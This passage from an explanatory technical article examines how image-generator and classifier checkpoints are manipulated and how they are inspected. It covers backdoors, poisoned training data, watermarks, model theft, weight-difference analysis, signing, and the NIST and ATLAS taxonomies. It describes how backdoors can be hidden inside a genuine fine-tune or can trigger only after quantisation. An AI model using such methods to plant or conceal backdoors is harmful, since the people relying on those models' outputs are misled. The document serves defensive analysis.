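The test easily survives these alterations, but 500 steps is a short fine-tuning run. Jiang and colleagues also describe twelve longer attacks on Stable Diffusion, each using LoRA adapters and lasting 2,000 steps. They report a single hit rate for these attacks, 61.4% at α = 0.01%, which is the same as the figure in their table for slight noise on the CIFAR-10 model. The 61.4% for Stable Diffusion may be a mistake, so it is uncertain how well the test works after longer fine-tuning.

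The last row of the table shows that the test misses imitation altogether. The new model was trained on the old model's pictures and never on the evidence set. Jiang and colleagues exclude imitation from their threat model, which covers only altered copies of stolen weights.

The test doesn't change the owner's model, so it doesn't reduce picture quality. Training the 50 networks takes about 100 hours on one data-centre graphics card, three times as long as training the CIFAR-10 model, and testing a suspect takes about 11 minutes. But the verifier needs the suspect's weights, so they can't test a hosted service if its operator refuses to hand them over.

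### How far to trust one in a million

The error rate depends on accurate thresholds. If unseen pictures scored below them 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, an innocent model would get about 25 hits among 5,000 pictures, and the test would wrongly reject H₀ about 87% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation requires the thresholds to reach their nominal rate.

They fit the thresholds to the owner's model and keep them for every suspect. A better model that reconstructs all pictures well might therefore score hits on pictures it wasn't trained on. They report a hit rate for only one suspect without the owner's weights, the new model in the last row of the table. A fairer trial would include many independently trained models. It would also test each suspect on a second set of pictures that no model was trained on, to check that its hit rate there stays near 0.1%.

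The second condition has a similar weakness. For CIFAR-10, the difference between the owner's model and the closest reference was 23.9 standard deviations, far above the required 2. But that reference, a public model, was also trained on CIFAR-10. If its developers used the standard training pictures, its training data included the evidence set too, so memorising that set can't explain the difference. The owner's model may reconstruct such pictures better in general.

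### When two models share a base or training data

A hit shows at most that a model learned from a picture, not whose weights it started with. If two developers independently train on the same collection, both models will memorise it, and the test could flag either model as stolen from the other.

Jiang and colleagues argue that an adversary has practically no chance of guessing which 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures form the evidence set. That makes it hard to remove exactly those pictures or claim them as one's own. Secrecy doesn't help against this false accusation, because a model trained on all 50,000 pictures was also trained on the 5,000. The evidence has to consist of pictures that no other developer could have used, such as the owner's unpublished photographs.

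Zhu and colleagues found that similar training data can make ownership tests give wrong results, even when the pictures differ. They studied image classifiers, which learn many of the same features when trained on similar data. To correct for this, they build two more models for comparison. The first keeps the common features, but a planted backdoor disrupts its memory of the owner's particular pictures. The second starts from the same base but trains without the pictures that the owner's model learned best. A small classifier then learns which differences in output are peculiar to the owner's model. The method relies on labels, so it doesn't transfer directly to image generators.

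A shared base weakens the evidence in another way. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 1,000 pictures and compared the result with the original and with an anime model from the same family. The differences were only 2.36 to 2.65 standard deviations, barely above the threshold of 2. Even a clear result would concern only those 1,000 pictures. It could show that a suspect model descends from the fine-tuned version or was trained on the same pictures, but it would give the owner no claim to what was already in Stable Diffusion.

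If the weights are available, comparing them directly can separate these cases. Horwitz and colleagues noticed that the difference between two LoRA versions of the same base model has low rank. When they included a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among versions of 1.5, its difference from each of the others had full rank. Suppose an owner has fine-tuned all the weights of a public base model and a thief has merged an adapter into the result. The suspect model then differs from the owner's model by a low-rank matrix and from the public base by a full-rank one, which is strong evidence that it came from the owner's model rather than directly from the base. The comparison fails if the thief fine-tunes every weight.

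The rank of the difference between two models' weights also can't show who copied whom, because it is the same whichever model is subtracted from the other. Secret training pictures can help. The owner's evidence set should produce hits in both models, while pictures that only the thief used should produce hits only in the thief's model. This method fails if the thief also stole the training data.

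## Telling the manipulations apart

An inspector who finds that somebody has changed a checkpoint still has to work out why. A low-rank difference from the original can come from a backdoor, a watermark or a harmless adapter, and a stolen model may be identical to its owner's. The five kinds of manipulation compare as follows:

| Manipulation | Who acts | Access needed | What changes in the weights | Who is harmed | What an ordinary user sees | What a checker must have | Usual cause of a false alarm |
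|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Someone who re-uploads a classifier, or an intruder on the machine that runs it | The weight file or the memory | One layer, one neuron or a few bits | Whoever relies on the answers | Correct answers, except on the chosen inputs | The weights, for the simplest edit; otherwise a reference copy or pictures of the right person | A legitimate edit that also lowers the rank |
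| Generator backdoor | A re-uploader, an adapter's author or a supplier of training data | The weights, an adapter or the data | Anything from one matrix to the whole model | Users, or the platform | Normal pictures until a prompt contains the trigger | The trigger or a reference copy | Unusual but harmless fine-tuning |
| Trigger-free change | A supplier of training data, or anyone who trains the model | The data or the weights | Small changes in many layers | Users and the people who see their pictures | A logo or feature that appears too often | A reference copy, many pictures and an idea of what to count | A bias that the model learned by accident |
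| Watermark | The owner | The owner's own weights | The image decoder, the denoiser or an adapter | Thieves, and sometimes users who want to stay anonymous | Almost nothing | The key or extractor | An unmarked picture that matches by chance |
| Theft | An insider, an intruder, a licensee or a customer | The file, or many queries | Often nothing | The owner | Nothing unusual | The owner's private model, key or secret training pictures | A shared base model or shared training data |

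Targeted misclassification can benefit the person whose face the attacker chooses. For example, someone on a watch list might pay an attacker to edit a system's weights so that it no longer matches their face to the list. This harms the police who rely on the system.

A trigger-free change can require the least access of these manipulations, because the attacker only has to publish a dataset that others download. Checking for one takes the most work, because the checker needs a reference copy, many pictures and a guess about what to count in them.

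A reference copy of the public base model isn't enough to detect theft. A stolen fine-tune and an honest one both differ from the base, so the checker needs something that only the owner has. A false alarm is also more serious here, because it means accusing an innocent developer of stealing.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files to make an altered checkpoint with the same hash as a given original. Even an attacker who prepares both files, one harmless and one harmful, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

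Users also need a trustworthy source for the correct hash, since an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash next to it. A digital signature helps because only the holder of the private key can produce it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model and signs the list of hashes:

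hᵢ = SHA-256(fileᵢ), s = Sign(private key, [h₁, h₂, …, hₙ])

The user's program recomputes all the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature s with the public key. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits prompts into tokens. Covering the tokenizer matters because altering it could change what an image generator's text encoder receives, even if every weight is intact. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

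Users still have to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker who re-uploads an altered model can validly sign it under their own name. A signer can use a certificate, Sigstore (a service that ties signatures to an online identity), or a bare key, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains comes with no certificate or other information. To check a model with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user has to enter the identity that the signer claims.

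A successful signature check shows only that nobody has changed the model's files since the key's holder signed them, although Maruseac and colleagues write that it confirms the model as "untampered and authentic". If a developer trains a model on Jang and colleagues' poisoned dataset and then signs it, the signature is valid, but the model still draws the logo. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore covers a model's files at rest, but not the origin of its training data or its outputs.

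OpenSSF plans to add information such as the sources of training data to the signed record. That would document the signer's claims about the data but would not verify that the data are clean.

Signing is voluntary. Maruseac and colleagues called the format ready for adoption in June 2025 and offer a software library that model-sharing platforms can build into their publishing process. A signature requirement alone would not have stopped the PoisonLoRA adapters, which Civitai and Liblib failed to flag, because the uploaders could have signed them. But it would make known developers harder to impersonate and help a platform trace several bad files to one account.

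### An upload described as a fine-tune

Suppose an inspector receives a checkpoint that its uploader describes as Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned for watercolours. The inspector has a reference copy of v1.5 and considers five explanations. The file may be an honest fine-tune, carry an owner's watermark, contain a backdoor, have a planted bias such as a recurring logo, or be a stolen copy of another company's private watercolour model. Several of these can be true at once. For example, a thief can add a backdoor to a stolen model.

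A test result favours explanation A over explanation B only if it is more probable under A:

odds of A against B after the test = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

If the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, the result doesn't help to decide between A and B, even if it looks alarming.

**File hash.** If the hash matches v1.5, the weights are the original ones and the description is false. The hash would differ under all five explanations, so a mismatch favours none of them. Even saving the same weights in another number format changes the hash. A match with the other company's private file would prove this is an exact copy, but only that company can supply the hash.

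**Signature.** A valid signature from a well-known watercolour studio makes it very unlikely that a stranger added a backdoor after the studio finished the model. The studio could still have planted one itself, or unknowingly trained on poisoned pictures. A model with an honest signature may also contain a watermark. A thief can sign a stolen model, so a signature from an unknown uploader is little evidence for or against theft. A dated entry in a public log would show that the real owner had the file first if the owner signed it before the uploader did. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature is weak evidence of anything.

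**Difference from the reference copy.** The inspector subtracts each matrix of v1.5 from its counterpart in the upload. Under all five explanations, some matrices should differ. If the hashes differ but the matrices don't, the uploader has only repackaged the original or changed another file. If the matrices have different dimensions, the upload doesn't descend from v1.5 in the way the uploader says.

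Rounding can obscure the result if one file stores weights with 16 bits and the other with 32. For weights between −0.5 and 0.5, rounding to 16 bits changes each weight by at most about 0.00012. These errors give the difference between the files full rank even if the real change has rank 1. But in a matrix of 768 by 768, independent rounding errors should produce no singular value above about 0.004, so the inspector can count only the singular values above that level.

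**Rank and location.** Full fine-tuning normally makes full-rank changes to many layers. A merged LoRA adapter leaves low-rank changes, but these could come from a harmless watercolour-style adapter, an AquaLoRA watermark, a MasqLoRA backdoor or an adapter trained on pictures with a logo. A change confined to the image decoder suggests a watermark such as Stable Signature, though the uploader may just have installed a better decoder.

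The plain version of EvilEdit is easier to recognise, because it would change 32 key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion v1.5, each by a rank-1 matrix along the trigger's text vector. Fine-tuning on watercolours would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. An undeclared correction with TIME could produce it, because EvilEdit uses the same formula. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence against the uploader's description than for a backdoor.

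An attacker can hide such an edit by adding it to a genuine fine-tune. The total difference is then F + E, where F comes from the fine-tuning and E from the edit. E stands out only if it is stronger than the largest changes in F.

The inspector gives both models the same prompts and starting noise. All the new pictures should look more like watercolours, whichever explanation is true. A logo that recurs across subjects suggests a planted or accidental bias, a zebra in place of a cat suggests a backdoor, and a hidden message that an owner can decode suggests a watermark.

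Normal pictures are weaker evidence. If 3,000 random prompts produce nothing suspicious, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind cause a visible anomaly, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But the attacker may have chosen a trigger phrase that is much rarer than that.

The inspector should also test the version that people will run. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that an attacker can prepare a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation.

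**Ownership test.** If another company claims the model, the inspector can check for that company's watermark, look for memorised pictures from its secret evidence set, or subtract its private weights from the uploaded ones. A low-rank difference from the private model and a full-rank difference from v1.5 would be strong evidence of theft. A watermark that v1.5 already had wouldn't be evidence of theft, because the uploader admits using v1.5. A negative result wouldn't clear the uploader, who may have erased the watermark or imitated the company's model. None of these tests can show whether the model also contains a backdoor.

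### Pairs that remain indistinguishable

After all six steps, the inspector may still be unable to separate these explanations:

- An honest fine-tune and a planted bias can have exactly the same weights, so only evidence from outside the file, such as messages between the people involved, can reveal the intention.
- An honest fine-tune and a backdoor look alike if the attacker trained the backdoor together with the watercolour style and the inspector never types the trigger.
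- A watermark may also look like ordinary fine-tuning to an inspector who lacks the owner's key.
- A backdoor and a watermark with a trigger remain hard to separate if the inspector sees an unexplained response but can't tell what it is for.
- An honest fine-tune and a stolen one both look like descendants of v1.5 if the owner of the private model doesn't come forward.

Better scanners could reduce the uncertainty about backdoors but probably not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the training data unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack. They also describe the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues as "information-theoretically undetectable". This overstates the result, because the 2022 proofs assume that the inspector has limited computing power.

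The uploader could publish the training pictures and settings so that the inspector can repeat the fine-tuning, but training involves randomness, which Vassilev and colleagues say makes training harder to verify. Even an exact repeat would confirm only that the pictures produce this model, and the pictures may contain a planted logo.

A platform can reject a file whose weights don't match its description without deciding which of the five explanations is right. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models that nobody can fully check as untrusted components and limiting the damage their outputs can do. For instance, a company could have someone look at each picture before publishing it, which would catch a zebra but might miss a faint logo.

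### The NIST and MITRE classifications

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones and then sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's objective. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which lists techniques by the stage of an attack at which someone uses them. The five manipulations fit into the two schemes roughly like this:

| Manipulation | NIST | ATLAS |
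|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model |
| Generator backdoor | Backdoor poisoning or model poisoning | Poison AI Model, with Insert Backdoor Trigger |
| Trigger-free change | Data poisoning, if it comes through the data | Poison AI Model |
| Watermark | A defence | Outside the definition of an attack |
| Theft | Model extraction, if it uses queries | Extract AI Model, or Exfiltration via Cyber Means |

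The ATLAS entry on poisoned models compares classifiers and generators in nearly the same way as the table at the start of this section. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*, which reprints the ATLAS definition, the change may be limited to "targeted categories" in predictive models or to topics, concepts or facts in generative ones. The entry covers direct changes to the weights as well as training on poisoned data, with or without a trigger. The separate entry for poisoned training data fits Jang and colleagues' logos less well, because MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* describes a planted weakness that a trigger activates later. ATLAS also has an entry for the re-upload route, in which someone publishes a poisoned variant of an open model.

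A watermark such as SleeperMark fits the definition of a poisoned model except that the definition refers to "adversaries", and the model's owner isn't one. NIST lists watermarking as a defence that helps people trace generated content.

NIST's taxonomy gives separate identifiers to some attacks that work in the same way. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that model poisoning has three identifiers, depending on the objective and the type of system, and that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder to use. For generative models, NIST's index lists model poisoning only as a supply chain attack, in which the victim gets the altered model from somebody else.

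NIST classes model extraction as a privacy breach, even if no personal data leak, because it counts losing confidential information about a model as a loss of privacy. Its index has no entry for simply copying the weight file. ATLAS classes such copying as exfiltration and groups it with extraction under intellectual property theft. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared the schemes, they found no counterpart to Rowhammer in ATLAS and matched it only to model extraction in NIST's list. Neither scheme therefore had an obvious place for a backdoor planted by flipping bits.

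Wang and Luan classify attacks by whether the thing acting is data or a model, and whether the thing acted on is data or a model. They put watermark removal under data acting on data and define it as changing a marked picture without access to the model. This definition excludes the attack in *When There Is No Decoder* that weakens a mark by altering the generator's weights. The distinction matters to an inspector because altering the weights leaves evidence in the checkpoint, while editing a picture does not.

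### Incidents outside research

Neither NIST nor ATLAS gives evidence that anyone has used a backdoored image generator outside research. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of poisoning, none involving an image generator. In 2016, users took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify the ransomware. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. A published image generator checkpoint doesn't keep learning this way, so an attacker has to poison the data before training or distribute an altered file.

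MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three ratings for how well documented a technique is: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. A late 2025 version of ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* rates both Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger as demonstrated. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site with a later copy of ATLAS, gives Poison AI Model the same rating, which implies that ATLAS had not linked that technique to a real attack on any kind of model.

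These ratings can't show that no such attack has happened. A victim who never types the trigger has nothing to report, and one who sees a strange picture may take it for an ordinary mistake by the model. The rating also depends on how ATLAS classifies an incident. The VirusTotal case involved a model trained on poisoned data, yet it didn't raise the rating of Poison AI Model. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now publishes updates every month, so a confirmed case could change the rating quickly.

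Theft has a longer record. The late 2025 version of ATLAS already rated exfiltration by ordinary hacking as realized and extraction through queries as only feasible, but PromptRiskDB now lists query-based extraction as realized too. These ratings cover AI models in general, so they don't show that anyone has extracted an image generator. NovelAI's complaint about circulating files is more direct evidence of image generator theft.

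ATLAS also rates the broader category Manipulate AI Model as realized. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* includes in this category changes to the weights, changes to the architecture, and malware that can run when somebody loads the file. ATLAS rates the first two only as demonstrated, so malware probably accounts for the higher rating. The risk of malicious code in an unknown checkpoint is therefore better documented than the risk of hidden changes to its weights.
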